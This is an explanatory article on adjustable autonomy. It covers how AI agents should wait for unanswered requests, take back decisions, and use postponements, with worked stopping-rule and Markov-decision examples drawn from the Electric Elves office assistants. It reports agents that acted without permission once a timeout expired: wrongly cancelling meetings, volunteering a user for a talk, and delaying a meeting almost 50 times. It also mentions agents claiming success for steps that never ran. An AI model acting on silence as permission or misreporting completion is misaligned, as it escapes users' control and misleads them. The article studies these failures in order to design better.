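# When people do not answer: how AI agents should wait, take back decisions and revise their autonomy

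## What goes wrong when an agent hands over a decision and nobody answers?

Adjustable autonomy is an AI agent's ability to change, during a task, which decisions it makes itself and which it leaves to others. An agent here is a program that carries out tasks on someone's behalf. For example, it might move a routine appointment without asking but let its user decide whether to cancel an important one. By the late 1990s researchers were studying such agents for offices, homes, online trade and space missions. They mostly wanted to know when an agent should pass a decision to a person, and they commonly assumed that the person would answer promptly.

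People are often busy, asleep or out of reach, so an agent that hands them a decision may have to choose whether to keep waiting or do something else. The AI agents of the 2020s, which carry out long tasks with access to email, files and calendars, face this problem too. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) says that an agent must decide when to act, ask, wait, interrupt, refuse or transfer control, while allowing for slow responses and for actions already under way. It describes these as established problems in adjustable autonomy. Much of the work on adjustable autonomy goes back to one office experiment that went wrong.

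### The first Electric Elves

The Electric Elves were a team of software assistants at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute. They ran around the clock from 1 June 2000, according to the project's paper, *Electric Elves*. Almost a dozen of them stayed active for seven months, according to a retrospective with the same main title (Tambe, Bowring and colleagues, 2008). Each assistant was called Friday, after Robinson Crusoe's servant, and worked for one member of a research group. If its user was running late for a meeting, Friday could reschedule the meeting and notify the other users through their Fridays. It could also volunteer its user for a research talk or order lunch.

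Friday often lacked information about where its user was or what the user intended, and users could tell it but would not put up with constant questions. Scerri, Tambe and colleagues (2000), in *Don't Cancel My Barcelona Trip*, tried to solve this by having each Friday learn two decision trees from its user's past choices. A decision tree is a branching series of questions about a situation (how many people are attending, where is the user now) that ends in a recommendation. The "action tree" used eleven attributes of the situation to predict what the user would want done, such as delaying the meeting by five minutes or cancelling it. The "asking tree" used twelve to predict whether the user wanted Friday to make that choice alone. It learned from a check-box in Friday's dialogue window, where users marked whether Friday should ask for confirmation in similar situations.

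In an early two-week trial with five people and real meetings, one user's action tree made no more errors after ten meetings, and this user gave Friday full autonomy. Another user's tree kept making errors, apparently because the user chose different remedies from one meeting to the next, and this user gave Friday no autonomy. The data are thin (20 decisions for one user, 10 for the other), but they hint at a plausible problem. The agent that has to ask most often is the one whose own guesses are worst, so it has the least to fall back on when nobody answers.

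*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011; first published in 2002) reports that the asking tree determined whether a Friday should ask its user, but not what it should do afterwards. Once a Friday had learned to leave a decision to its user, it waited indefinitely. Colleagues sat in the meeting room waiting for word from the missing person's Friday, which was itself waiting for the missing person. The researchers then set a limit of five minutes, after which Friday acted alone, and performance improved. But when they ran the system day and night, it produced some failures that they call dramatic, four of which they describe.

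Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had over-generalised from its training examples. A time limit plays no part in that account. Pynadath's Friday wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting because its five-minute limit ran out and it had to choose. Another Friday delayed a single meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time, for a total of about four hours. It applied a learned rule correctly at every step but lacked foresight, because the rule did not count the nuisance to the other participants or compare fifty short delays with one long one. Tambe's Friday also volunteered him for a presentation that he did not want to give, because it had over-generalised from a few examples and acted on the result when the time limit expired.

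The time limit played a part in two of the four failures, and in one of them it exposed a mistake that Friday had already learned. The researchers chose these cases as illustrations and do not say how many decisions went well, so the cases show how such a system fails but not how often. They concluded that Friday should have considered how bad a wrong cancellation would be, used a delay that would do little harm to give its user more time, and planned ahead. They thought Friday might eventually have learned all this from examples, but only from a very large number of them.

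### Terms for the problem

When Friday left a decision to its user, it made a *handover*. A handover gives a particular decision to a person or another agent, and the research literature calls it a "transfer of control". It does not guarantee that an answer will come, or when, or how good it will be. The end of the five minutes was a *timeout*, the moment at which an agent stops waiting. The *default action* is what happens then if nobody has answered. Friday's was to take back the decision and act on its own guess. Scerri and colleagues write this arrangement as H(5)A, meaning that the human has the decision for up to five minutes and then the agent has it. The earlier, endless wait is written as H.

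*Wait cost* is the harm done by leaving a decision unmade until a given time. For a meeting, it is small an hour beforehand and rises once people are in the room. Scerri and colleagues assume that it generally does not fall over time, and that it stops growing at some deadline, when the damage is complete. How fast it rises depends partly on how much the agent needs from the person. Scerri and colleagues cite an experiment by Goodrich and colleagues with remotely operated robots under four control systems, in which the robots with more autonomy were less affected when their operator neglected them.

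*Decision quality* is the expected value of a decision when a given person or agent makes it, including the harm from mistakes. An agent can be accurate and still have poor decision quality. If it guesses right nine times in ten, a right guess is worth 1, and a wrong guess that cancels an important meeting is worth −20, then the average value of its guesses is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20, or −1.1. This agent does harm on average when it decides alone. Decision quality can also change while the agent waits, as new information comes in.

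A *postponement*, known in the literature as a "coordination change" and written D, is an action that moves the deadline but does some harm of its own. If Friday delays a meeting by 15 minutes, everyone is somewhat inconvenienced, but the harm from the user's silence drops back to what it was 15 minutes earlier. The Friday that made almost 50 delays was repeating the same small postponement.

Of the two early designs, the endless wait did not account for the harm caused by delay. The five-minute limit did so crudely, but it did not account for decision quality. It returned the decision to Friday in exactly the situations where, as far as Friday had learned, the user did not want Friday to decide.

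### Where a request can stall

An agent that gets no answer usually cannot tell why. A request must pass through six stages before it has any effect, and it can stall at any of them.

| Stage | How silence can arise | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Sent | The request never leaves the agent's own system | Check the log and send it again |
| Delivered | The network is down or the phone is off | Try another channel |
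| Seen | The message sits unread in an inbox | Send a reminder |
| Decided | The person is still thinking, lacks some fact, or does not realise that the decision is theirs | Wait, supply the fact, or ask someone else |
| Answer received | The reply gets lost, or reaches a program that has already stopped | Ask the person to confirm |
| Action taken | The answer arrives, but the step does not run | Check the result itself |

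Different causes of silence need different remedies, so an agent that treats all silence alike will often pick a remedy that cannot work. A reminder won't reach someone whose phone is off, and it will only interrupt someone who is halfway through reading the contract they have to decide on. Scerri and colleagues describe part of this problem when they note that, after a handover by email, an agent may not know whether the user has read the message, and the user may not know that the decision is now theirs.

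Today's agents add problems at the late stages, where one program waits for another. *RECEIPT* (2026) examines AI agents' commands that do not return as expected. A long build (the automatic process that turns source code into a working program) and an unanswered question can both end in a timeout, so they may look the same to the agent. A command can also return the code that conventionally means success even though it skipped the action it was supposed to perform. *RECEIPT* calls this a "false return", and uses "false success" for an agent's claim of completion that then fails verification. In such a case the person may have no silence to notice, because the agent has reported the approved step as done even though it never happened.

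### What an agent can do while it waits

The simplest option is to keep waiting, which disturbs nobody but lets the harm from the delay grow. The agent can also remind the person, which takes some of their attention. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models this demand on attention in two parts, the interruption when a question arrives and the time spent answering it. Under this model, only the interruption counts if the agent withdraws a question before the person takes it up.

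Asking someone else makes sense when that person can decide nearly as well. In the Electric Elves, several people could give the next research talk, and bids from their Friday agents might arrive over several days. Either the agent running the auction or the human team leader could close it and name a speaker. The agent could not easily judge whether a better bid was still to come, or whether the leader had a particular speaker in mind.

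Postponement is worth considering wherever the deadline can move, though some delays are much more disruptive than others. Friday could delay an ordinary meeting by various lengths of time. To postpone the choice of a speaker, it would have had to reschedule the whole research meeting, which Scerri and colleagues judged too disruptive to be useful.

An agent with several tasks can work on something else while it waits for an answer. In the model of Wang and colleagues, the agent continues with whatever does not depend on the answer. It can also keep searching old records for the missing fact, and it withdraws the question if it finds the fact first. An agent with plenty of other work can therefore do better by asking earlier, because the person can answer while the work proceeds. Friday could not wait this way when its user was late and the meeting was about to start.

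Some systems have a *safe fallback*, a state prepared in advance that limits harm while no person is in control. For example, a car can stop. There is no equally clear fallback for a meeting, because cancelling it, delaying it or leaving everyone to wait would each cause problems for someone. Finally, the agent can take back the decision and make it alone.

An agent can combine these options in sequence, for instance by asking the user, postponing, asking again and only then deciding. Such a planned sequence is called a *transfer-of-control strategy*, and the later version of the Electric Elves used these strategies.

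### Questions and permissions

What an agent may do about silence also depends on what it asked for. Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input*, a guide for developers who build on the company's AI model Claude, distinguishes clarifying questions from approval requests. Claude asks a *clarifying question* when it needs information or a preference, such as which database to use for a new project, and it may already be allowed to act. When Claude needs permission, for example to delete files, it makes an *approval request* and is not allowed to go ahead without a yes.

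If a clarifying question goes unanswered, the agent can choose the more likely database, record the assumption and carry on. It risks a wrong guess, and the considerations about decision quality and the losses from waiting apply directly. If an approval request goes unanswered, a better guess does not help, because the agent lacks authority. A search like the one in the model of Wang and colleagues may well find a purchasing specification in last year's orders, but it cannot find a permission that nobody has given.

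The early Friday applied the same timeout to questions of fact and questions of authority. Users knew better than Friday whether they would attend a meeting, but that was a question of fact. Whether Friday could commit a user to a talk was a question of authority, and the check-box existed to find out where users wanted to keep that authority. Yet after five minutes, Friday treated silence as permission. Developers could easily make the same mistake today. In the software that Anthropic describes, permission requests and clarifying questions reach the developer's application through a single function, and the application has to check which it has received. If a developer gave that function one time limit and one default action, the application would handle silence the same way in both cases, as Friday did.

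### Rules that choose only once

Most early systems chose between asking and acting with a one-shot rule, which compares the options once and commits to the better one. Some agents handed over a decision when they were very uncertain, others when a mistake could do serious harm or when they lacked the ability to decide. Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) describes the classic example, LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read a user's incoming email and offered to put appointments in the calendar.

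LookOut estimated the probability p that the user wanted this help. Each combination of what the program did and what the user wanted had a value between 0 and 1. The expected value of acting is p times the value of a wanted action plus (1 − p) times the value of an unwanted one, and the same sum gives the value of doing nothing. The two are equal at the threshold

T = L / (L + B),

where L is what the user loses by an unwanted action and B is what the user gains by a wanted one. Above T the program should act, and below it the program should leave the user alone. Asking the user is a third option with its own pair of values, and it usually splits the single threshold into two. The following values are invented for illustration.

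| | User wants help | User does not |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Act | 1.0 | 0.0 |

With these numbers the program should do nothing while p is below 37.5%, act when p is above 87.5%, and ask in between.

The value of 0.9 for asking a user who wants help assumes that the user replies. Suppose the user replies only half the time, and an unanswered question leaves the appointment unmade. The 0.9 then drops to 0.65, halfway to the value of doing nothing, and asking is best only when p is between about 55% and 67%. With an unreliable respondent, the rule therefore favors doing nothing over a wider range of low probabilities and acting alone over a wider range of high ones. Even with this correction, the rule covers only a single choice, so it doesn't specify how long the agent should wait for a reply or what it should do when the wait is over.

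Scerri and colleagues slightly overstate the objection when they write that LookOut does not address the possibility that no timely response arrives. If the user ignored its question, LookOut waited for a while, made an apologetic gesture and disappeared from the screen. It waited longer when it estimated that the user was more likely to want help. So it had a timeout and a default action, which was to do nothing. Doing nothing worked because it did little harm. The user could still open the calendar by hand, and no colleagues were sitting in a meeting room. Scerri and colleagues' deeper point still holds, because the best option changed when they recalculated the value of LookOut's options with a penalty for waiting that grew faster and faster, and Horvitz's thresholds contain no term for that penalty.

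Advice for builders of AI agents still includes one-shot rules. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has an agent escalate to a person if its estimated chance of success falls below a threshold, if the action is irreversible, or if the cost exceeds what the agent may spend alone. These are sensible grounds for asking, but the rule does not account for a missing reply. For long tasks, the guide suggests that the agent pause, notify the person by email or Slack, and resume when the person approves. If nobody replies, an agent that does only this stays paused, as the first Fridays did.

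## How long should an agent wait before deciding for itself?

To find the right time limit, Scerri and colleagues assign a value to whole plans, such as H(5)A, the five-minute limit that the early Fridays used. An agent can compare these plans before it starts and follow the one with the highest expected utility, which is the average value over all possible outcomes.

Their model has four ingredients: the decision quality of everyone who could decide, the probability of a reply by any given time, the wait cost, and the effect and price of any postponement. Without postponements the calculation is short. Suppose an agent asks a person at time 0 and will act alone at time T if no reply has come. If the person replies at some earlier time t, the result is worth the person's decision quality minus the wait cost so far, or Qₕ − W(t). If the person stays silent, the result is worth the agent's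 own decision quality minus the wait cost at the timeout, or Qₐ − W(T). The expected utility of the plan is

V(T) = ∫₀ᵀ p(t) [Qₕ − W(t)] dt + S(T) [Qₐ − W(T)],

where p(t) is the probability density of the reply time and S(T) is the probability that no reply has come by T. The integral covers every case in which the person decides, and the last term covers the case in which the agent does. With T at five minutes, V(T) is the value of H(5)A. With T at zero the agent acts alone at once, which is strategy A. As T grows without limit the plan turns into H, the endless wait of the first Fridays. To find out how long to wait, the agent looks for the T that makes V(T) largest.

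It also needs a description of how people reply. The *response rate*, r, is the chance per minute that a person who has not yet answered will answer. Scerri and colleagues keep it constant in their worked cases, so a person who has been silent for an hour is as likely to answer in the next minute as one who has just received the question. They found this a reasonable approximation for users who move around during the day. With a constant rate, S(T) is e^(−rT) and the average reply time is 1/r.

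### The stopping rule

Suppose T minutes have passed in silence and the agent is considering one more minute before it acts.

1. The person answers during that minute with a probability of about r. The decision is then worth Qₕ instead of Qₐ, so the extra minute gains r × (Qₕ − Qₐ) on average.
2. The delay does further harm, whether or not an answer comes. The wait cost rises by about W′(T), its growth per minute at that moment.
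3. While the gain is larger than the rise in cost, the agent should go on waiting. When the rise in cost overtakes the gain, it should take the decision back.

A whole minute is only an approximation, but the rule is exact for very short intervals. Differentiating V(T) gives

V′(T) = S(T) × [r(Qₕ − Qₐ) − W′(T)],

and since S(T) is always positive, the value of the plan rises or falls with the sign of the bracket. (If the agent's own decision quality improves while it waits, the improvement per minute counts as a further gain.)

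The rule leaves out the harm that the delay has already done, because the agent cannot undo it by acting now. Similarly, Sherzer and Kerner (2017), in *Customers' abandonment strategy in an M/G/1 queue*, assume that customers in a line consider only future waiting, not the time they have already waited.

Here is an invented example. A person's decision is worth 100 and the agent's is worth 40. The wait cost after t minutes is t²/2, so it grows by t per minute: slowly at first, then faster and faster. The average reply takes five minutes, which makes the response rate 0.2 per minute. Each minute of waiting therefore gains 0.2 × 60, or 12. The wait cost grows by 12 per minute when t reaches 12, so the best timeout is 12 minutes. For these numbers the integral works out as

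V(T) = 100 − 60e^(−T/5) − 25[1 − (1 + T/5)e^(−T/5)].

The middle term is the expected loss from cases where the agent has to decide, and the last is the expected wait cost. The table shows this case and three variations.

| Average reply time | Agent's decision quality | Act at once | Five-minute timeout | Best timeout | Wait forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 40 | 40 | 71 | 77 (at 12 minutes) | 75 |
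| 5 minutes | −200 | −200 | −17 | 75 (at 60 minutes) | 75 |
| 60 minutes | 40 | 40 | 33 | 40.5 (at 1 minute) | −3,500 |
| 60 minutes | −200 | −200 | −188 | −188 (at 5 minutes) | −3,500 |

In the top row, any time limit between 10 and 15 minutes works about equally well, coming within 0.3 points of the best, because nearly nine in ten people have replied by then. A five-minute limit does worse than no limit at all.

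The second row differs only in that the agent's own decision would do serious harm. The five-minute limit now produces an average loss, because a person who takes five minutes on average is still silent after five minutes 37% of the time, and each time the agent then makes a decision worth −200. The early Fridays went wrong in this situation. An agent that followed the stopping rule would wait up to an hour, by which time the person has almost certainly replied.

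When the person is slow to respond, a long wait does severe harm. The agent should wait one minute and then act. That minute adds only half a point to the value of acting at once, so the question may not be worth asking if it disturbs the person at all. The formula leaves out the harm of interrupting someone, but the planning program that Scerri and colleagues built from it does include a penalty for contacting the user, which is larger for a message to a mobile phone than for a box on the office computer.

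### When an agent should never take the decision back

In the example, the wait cost accelerates. If it grows steadily instead, the stopping rule implies that an agent that was right to ask should never take the decision back. Suppose each minute of delay loses 6 points, however long the agent has already waited, and everything else is as in the top row of the table. Each minute of waiting still gains 12 points, so the agent should ask. After ten silent minutes, or even a day, the next minute still gains 12 and loses 6, so the agent should keep waiting.

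Waiting indefinitely is the best plan here, even though it resembles the endless wait that left people sitting in a meeting room, because the agent's prospects are the same at every moment. However long it has waited, it can expect five more minutes of silence, at a total penalty of 30 points, followed by a decision 60 points better than its own. Waiting forever is worth 70 points on average, and a five-minute timeout lowers that to 59. If the penalty were more than 12 points per minute, the agent should act at once. At exactly 12, every timeout is equally good, so no penalty per minute makes it strictly better to wait for a while and then give up. Scerri and colleagues draw the same conclusion: even where the total penalty for waiting could become high, the best plan may be to hand over the decision and wait indefinitely.

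*A model for rational abandonments from invisible queues* (Mandelbaum and Shimkin, 2000) had already reached the same result for telephone queues. It considers a caller on hold who cannot see how long the queue is. The caller gets a fixed benefit from being served and loses a fixed amount for each minute of waiting. The best time to hang up, if there is one, is when the response rate falls to the ratio of the loss per minute to the benefit. This is the same stopping rule, with the benefit of service in place of the gap in decision quality. If the response rate is constant or rising, a rational caller hangs up immediately or never does.

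Real callers do hang up partway. Mandelbaum and Shimkin cite AT&T studies in which 44% of callers gave up after a 15-second wait and 69% after 30 seconds, and they call their own basic result unsatisfactory as a description of behavior. They changed the model so that callers suspect the system has forgotten them, and the response rate falls as the silence goes on. *Rational Abandonment from Tele-Queues* (Shimkin and Mandelbaum, 2004) keeps the ordinary queue but makes each extra moment of waiting worse than the last, which also makes it rational to wait for a limited time. A designer who gives an agent a timeout is therefore relying on at least one of three conditions: a reply becomes less likely as the silence continues, waiting becomes increasingly harmful, or the agent's own decision improves as it waits.

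The model of AI agents by Wang and colleagues has a steady delay cost and a person who is available with the same probability in every period. Its agents cannot guess, so after asking, an agent with no other work left can only search its records or wait. It should search again whenever

q × (η + w/a) > c,

where q is the chance that the next search succeeds, η is the cost of the person's time in answering, w is the cost of each period of delay, a is the chance that the person is available in a given period, and c is the cost of a search. A successful search saves the answer and an average wait of 1/a periods. In one of their examples the first search has a 30% chance of success, and the chance falls with each failure because the fact looks less and less likely to be in the records. The agent gives up after five failures and simply waits. From then on nothing in the model changes from one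 period to the next, so even if the agent were able to guess, a guess that was not worth making at the start of that wait would not become worth making later.

### Whether to take it back, and when

Scerri and colleagues give the general condition for taking a decision back (Lemma 1). An agent should plan to do so eventually if, at some moment before the deadline, the further harm from delay that it expects from leaving the decision with the person indefinitely is greater than the gap in quality between the person's decision and its own.

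The formula printed with the lemma does not quite match these words. It weights future wait costs by the chances of a reply at the time the agent first asked. An agent that has already waited without a reply should use the chances given that none has come yet, which are higher for every later moment because a reply at any earlier moment has been ruled out. In the first example, after 12 minutes without a reply, the printed formula gives an expected further wait cost of about −58, even though waiting can never reduce the harm already done, while the corrected formula gives 85.

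With the correction, the expected further wait cost after T silent minutes in that example is 5T + 25, which passes the quality gap of 60 at seven minutes. Any timeout longer than seven minutes therefore beats waiting forever, and any shorter one does worse, which is why the five-minute limit did poorly. The best time to act is minute 12, because waiting a little longer is still worthwhile until then, even though waiting forever stops being better than acting at minute seven. We can therefore use the lemma to check whether a plan should end with the agent deciding, but we need the minute-by-minute rule to find when it should decide.

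The minute-by-minute rule also has a weakness, because it is based only on the next step. Shimkin and Mandelbaum describe callers as "myopic" if they hang up as soon as the value of waiting starts to fall. They think real people may well behave this way, since callers know little about how very long waits turn out. Hanging up then is best if the value of waiting rises to a single peak, but it can be a mistake if the value falls and then rises again.

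A deadline can produce that, because the wait cost stops growing there. Suppose this happens after 15 minutes in the example, when everyone has left the meeting room. Under the myopic rule, the agent still acts at minute 12, for an average value of 77. But the wait cost would grow for only three more minutes, and an agent that keeps waiting for the person gets 80. The lemma gives the right answer here, because the expected further wait cost at minute 12 is about 30, well below the gap of 60, and it stays below 60 at every other moment.

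Whether this advice is sensible depends on how useful the answer still is by then. In the calculation, a reply after the deadline has the same quality as a prompt one. That may be true for a choice between two suppliers, but it is doubtful for a meeting whose participants have gone home. The general model allows decision quality to change over time, and a designer who includes a deadline should use that option.

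### The figures for the Electric Elves

Scerri and colleagues applied the model to Friday's decisions about meetings. They estimated that users took an average of five minutes to answer a dialog box on their office computer, an hour to answer a message on a handheld device, and two days to decide whether to give a research talk. They assumed that the user's decision was about as good as Friday's for some meetings and ten times as valuable for others. They also assumed that the harm from waiting grew exponentially, multiplying by the same factor every minute.

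The table gives the resulting values for users who stay in one place. HA means asking and then acting at the best moment. HDA adds a postponement before the agent acts. The last column shows the strategy that Friday's planning program followed. It began with postponements, which allowed time to reduce uncertainty about the user.

| Meeting and user's location | A | H | HA | HDA | Friday's strategy |
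|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, active participant: in the office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 | DDHDA |
| Small meeting: away from the department | 14.8 | −6 × 10⁷ | 31.4 | 28.0 | DDHA |
| Small meeting: at the meeting place | 14.8 | −2 × 10⁵ | 39.2 | 39.1 | HA |
| Large meeting, passive participant: in the office | 14.6 | −7 × 10¹² | 30.74 | 30.65 | DDHA |
| Large meeting: away from the department | 14.6 | −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 | 7.7 | DDHA |
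| Large meeting: at the meeting place | 14.5 | −7 × 10¹⁴ | 25.1 | 23.5 | HA |

Asking the user and then acting is worth far more than acting at once when the user is in the office, but the advantage is smaller when the user is elsewhere. The advantage disappears for a large meeting when the user is away from the department, because the user is so unlikely to reply in time that the best wait is close to zero, much as in the third row of the invented example. A single fixed timeout therefore cannot suit all six situations.

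The values for waiting forever deserve less trust. A harm of 2 × 10¹⁷ is implausible for arriving late to a meeting when a good decision is worth about 40 on the same scale. The figures are this large because the model makes the harm from waiting grow exponentially. If the percentage by which harm grows each minute exceeds the response rate, harm grows faster than the chance of continued silence shrinks, and only the deadline keeps the expected harm finite. Scerri and colleagues chose an exponential curve because it makes long delays much worse than short ones and simplifies the mathematics, but they mention that a polynomial would also have worked. In the invented example, with the polynomial and an average reply time of five minutes, waiting forever came within about two points of the best plan. The stranded meetings are good evidence for their conclusion that Friday should never simply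 wait, but the size of the numbers does not strengthen it.

The table shows that the far more detailed planning program chose roughly the same strategies as the simple model. Its values were calculated, not measured, so it cannot show that users were better off.

In the auctions for research talks, the stakes and the pattern of bids hardly varied from week to week, so the model implied that one strategy would work every time. Scerri and colleagues replaced the planning program for this decision with three lines of code that left the choice to the human team leader and then took it back. The agent's decisions improved as it received more bids, so it had more reason to act the longer it waited. In the records of three past auctions, the program had closed the bidding with 25%, 14% and 29% of the available time remaining. The three lines of code would have closed it with 26%, 20% and 23%.

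They also tested the model on randomly generated situations with between 3 and 25 possible decision-makers, always including an agent that could decide instantly but less well than the others. When the harm from waiting grew very slowly, the best plan was usually to hand the decision to the best decision-maker and leave it there. When the harm grew fast, the best plan was usually to give that decision-maker a brief chance and then take the decision back.

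### What the model takes for granted

To use the stopping rule, an agent needs values for how good the person's decision would be and how good its own would be, and it may not have them. The Friday program treated every answer a user gave as correct. Wang and colleagues also assume correct answers, and they leave unknown parameters to future research.

The agent must also measure every kind of harm on one scale. When Friday waits, it mostly harms colleagues, but when it guesses wrong, much of the harm falls on its user. Someone has to decide how many minutes of other people's time a wrongly cancelled meeting is worth, and that decision directly determines the timeout. If the harm from waiting in the first example counted double, the best timeout would fall from 12 minutes to 6. Scerri and colleagues varied the weights in Friday's planning program and found that small changes around the values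 they used made little difference to its plans. Small changes around some other values made a large difference, and they warn that other applications might fall in that range.

The most dangerous assumption is that the agent judges its own competence correctly. Suppose the agent in the second row of the invented example believes its decisions are worth 40 when they are worth −200. It will act after 12 minutes instead of 60, and the average result will fall from 75 to about 55. If it believes they are worth 90, it will wait only two minutes, and the average result will be about −103. The more an agent overrates itself, the less time it gives the person to stop a mistake. The opposite error does much less harm here. An agent whose decisions are worth 40 but which believes they are worth −200 will wait an hour and lose only about two points. This is a reason to start with a low estimate of the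 agent's competence when the person usually replies quickly, though underestimating it does more harm when replies are slow and each minute of waiting matters more.

In principle, an agent can allow for doubt by averaging the possible values of its decision. If it thinks the decision is equally likely to be worth 40 or −200, it should use −80, which gives a timeout of 36 minutes. This helps only if the agent knows it is in doubt, and the early Fridays that had over-generalised from a few examples presumably did not know.

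Even an agent with perfect knowledge may do something harmful, because it can only wait or decide, and the rule picks the less bad option. In the last row of the invented example, the agent knows that its decision is worth −200, but correctly makes it after five minutes because a slow reply would be even worse.

The model also represents permission badly, for a related reason. A designer might represent "the agent is not allowed to do this" as a very large penalty for acting alone. But in the first example, an agent whose own decision is worth −2,000 would wait seven hours for the person and then act without permission. As long as the wait cost keeps accelerating, a larger penalty delays the action but doesn't prevent it.

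Friday's users wanted guarantees about what it would do, so Scerri and colleagues let them enter constraints that took priority over expected utility, however large the expected gain. A user could forbid Friday to act alone in a given situation, for example when the user was in the office at meeting time and was sure to answer. Some users forbade it to move meetings into the lunch hour. Together, the users' constraints, ten in total, excluded 1,180 of the 2,760 situations in the planning program. In the remaining situations, Friday had about two and a half permitted actions on average and chose among them by expected utility.

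## How can an agent buy time and change its plan while it waits?

An agent that can only wait or decide sometimes has no good option. In the last row of the invented example, the person's decision is worth 100 and the agent's is worth −200, replies take an hour on average, and the loss from waiting t minutes is t²/2. The agent's best plan is to wait five minutes and then decide itself if no reply has come, but the average result is still about −188. Postponing gives the agent another option, though it has a drawback of its own.

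### What a postponement is worth

Scerri and colleagues describe a postponement by two numbers: d, the time by which it moves the deadline, and c, its price. If the agent postpones at time Δ and someone makes the decision at a later time t, the result is worth

Q − W(Δ) − [W(t − d) − W(Δ − d)] − c,

where Q is the decision quality of whoever decides. The harm done before the postponement, W(Δ), remains, so people already sitting in the meeting room don't get back the minutes they have lost. After it, harm grows as slowly as it did d minutes earlier.

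Suppose the agent in the example postpones by one hour as soon as it has asked, at a price of 20, and that waiting does no harm during that hour. The person answers within the hour with a probability of 63%. Otherwise the agent is back where it started, with a plan worth −188. The average result is

−20 + 0.632 × 100 + 0.368 × (−188) ≈ −26.

This is 162 points better than before. Gaining the hour would be worth losing up to about 182 points, the 63% chance of an answer multiplied by the 288 points an answer adds.

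Lemma 2 gives the general condition that a postponement belongs in a plan if it raises the plan's expected value by more than the penalty for postponing. The formula printed with the lemma counts only the reduction in wait cost, which is enough when the postponement does not affect who finally decides. In the example, the formula would lead the agent to reject a very worthwhile postponement. The best plan without a postponement has an expected wait cost of only about 12, so a postponement could not reduce the wait cost by more than that, and a penalty of 20 would look too high. But almost all of the benefit comes from cases in which the person decides instead of the agent.

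The benefit also depends on how quickly people reply. Scerri and colleagues plotted the benefit for cases where the loss from waiting grows exponentially, and found that it is largest when a reply is neither very likely nor very unlikely. The invented example shows the same pattern.

| Average reply time | Best plan without postponement | With a one-hour postponement at a price of 20 |
|---|---|---|
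| 1 minute | 99 | 80 |
| 5 minutes | 75 | 80 |
| 30 minutes | −155 | 45 |
| 1 hour | −188 | −26 |
| 4 hours | −199 | −153 |
| 1 day | −200 | −208 |

The postponement helps most when the person takes about half an hour to reply on average. Someone who usually answers within a minute would have answered without it, so the agent loses 20 points and gains almost nothing. Someone who takes a day on average will probably not answer during the extra hour either.

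Scerri and colleagues point out that postponements are useful in fewer situations when the wait cost grows slowly, and worthless after the deadline, when the wait cost has stopped growing.

### How many times to postpone

If the person is still silent after an hour, the agent can postpone again, but the price will probably be higher. Scerri and colleagues note that a third delay annoys the other participants in a meeting much more than the first. Suppose that three successive one-hour postponements have prices of 20, 40 and 80. To value the whole series, the agent can start at the end and work backward:

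1. After three silent hours, the agent returns to the plan worth −188.
2. Before the third postponement, its prospects are −80 + 63 + 0.368 × (−188), or about −86. That is better than −188, so the third postponement is worth its price.
3. Before the second, they are −40 + 63 + 0.368 × (−86), or about −8.
4. Before the first, they are −20 + 63 + 0.368 × (−8), or about 40.

A fourth postponement, with a penalty of 160, would add about one more point because the penalty is still below 182. A fifth, with a penalty of 320, would do harm. So if the penalty doubles each time, the agent should be prepared to postpone four times. If the penalty rose fivefold each time, two postponements would be best, and if it rose tenfold, only one would be worthwhile. More generally, Lemma 3 states that for any number of postponements, some conditions make that number the best choice. A designer therefore cannot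 choose one number that suits every application.

If the penalty for postponing stayed at 20, the agent should keep postponing until the person answered. The Friday agent that delayed a meeting almost 50 times did much the same, because its learned rule treated every delay like the first.

The agent could also buy all three hours at once. If one three-hour postponement costs 40, the average result is −40 + 0.950 × 100 + 0.050 × (−188), or about 46. Both plans give the person the same three hours, so they differ only in price. In the series, the agent pays for each later hour only if the person is still silent, but the total still averages 45.5, which is more than 40. If each hour had kept its original price of 20, the total would have averaged 30, and the series would have been the better plan.

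Scerri and colleagues report that the improved Friday did not repeat the 50 delays because one long postponement had a higher expected utility than many short ones. In their example, this depends on the nuisance accumulating with each delay and on the designer including that in the penalty. They also ruled out a fourth delay by giving it an infinite penalty.

### A plan for every situation

The backward calculation above is a small *Markov decision process*, the method the improved Friday used to choose its actions. A Markov decision process has four parts.

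| Part | Meaning | In Friday's program for a meeting |
|---|---|---|
| States | The situations that can arise | The time relative to the meeting, the user's location, the number of earlier delays, and any answer from the user |
| Actions | What the agent can do in each state | Ask the user, wait, delay or cancel the meeting, or announce whether the user will attend |
| Transition probabilities | How likely each action is to lead to each new state | The chance that the user answers in the next interval, or walks from the office to the meeting |
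| Rewards | The immediate benefit or harm of each step | The value of the meeting and of the user's presence, minus the harm from waiting, delays and interruptions |

The value of a state is the value of the best action available in it:

V(s) = maxₐ [R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)].

R(s, a) is the immediate reward for taking action a in state s, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that this leads to state s′, so the sum gives the average value of what comes next. In the backward calculation, the state was the number of hours bought so far, and each line compared buying another hour with giving up. For larger problems, a program starts with rough values for all the states and recalculates them until they settle. The settled values give a *policy*, a list of the best action for every state.

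"Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present state, so anything in the past that still matters must be part of that state. If Friday's states had left out the number of earlier delays, Friday would again have treated every delay as the first.

With a policy, an agent can change what it does at every step without planning again. It checks which state it is in, looks up the action for that state, carries it out and checks again. If the user leaves the office, or another minute passes in silence, the next action may change. But the policy covers only the situations its designers listed. If the building's network fails and no state represents that failure, the agent will act as if the user simply hasn't answered.

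Friday's program had 2,800 states for each meeting, mainly because it divided time very finely. It used the user's location as a clue to their intentions, which it did not represent directly. For example, it treated a user who was away from the department shortly before a meeting as unlikely to arrive on time. The nuisance of a delay depended on how many people were attending, how long the delay was and how much notice they had. Friday could also wait before asking the user, which made sense when a meeting was many hours away and the user could not yet say whether they would be late.

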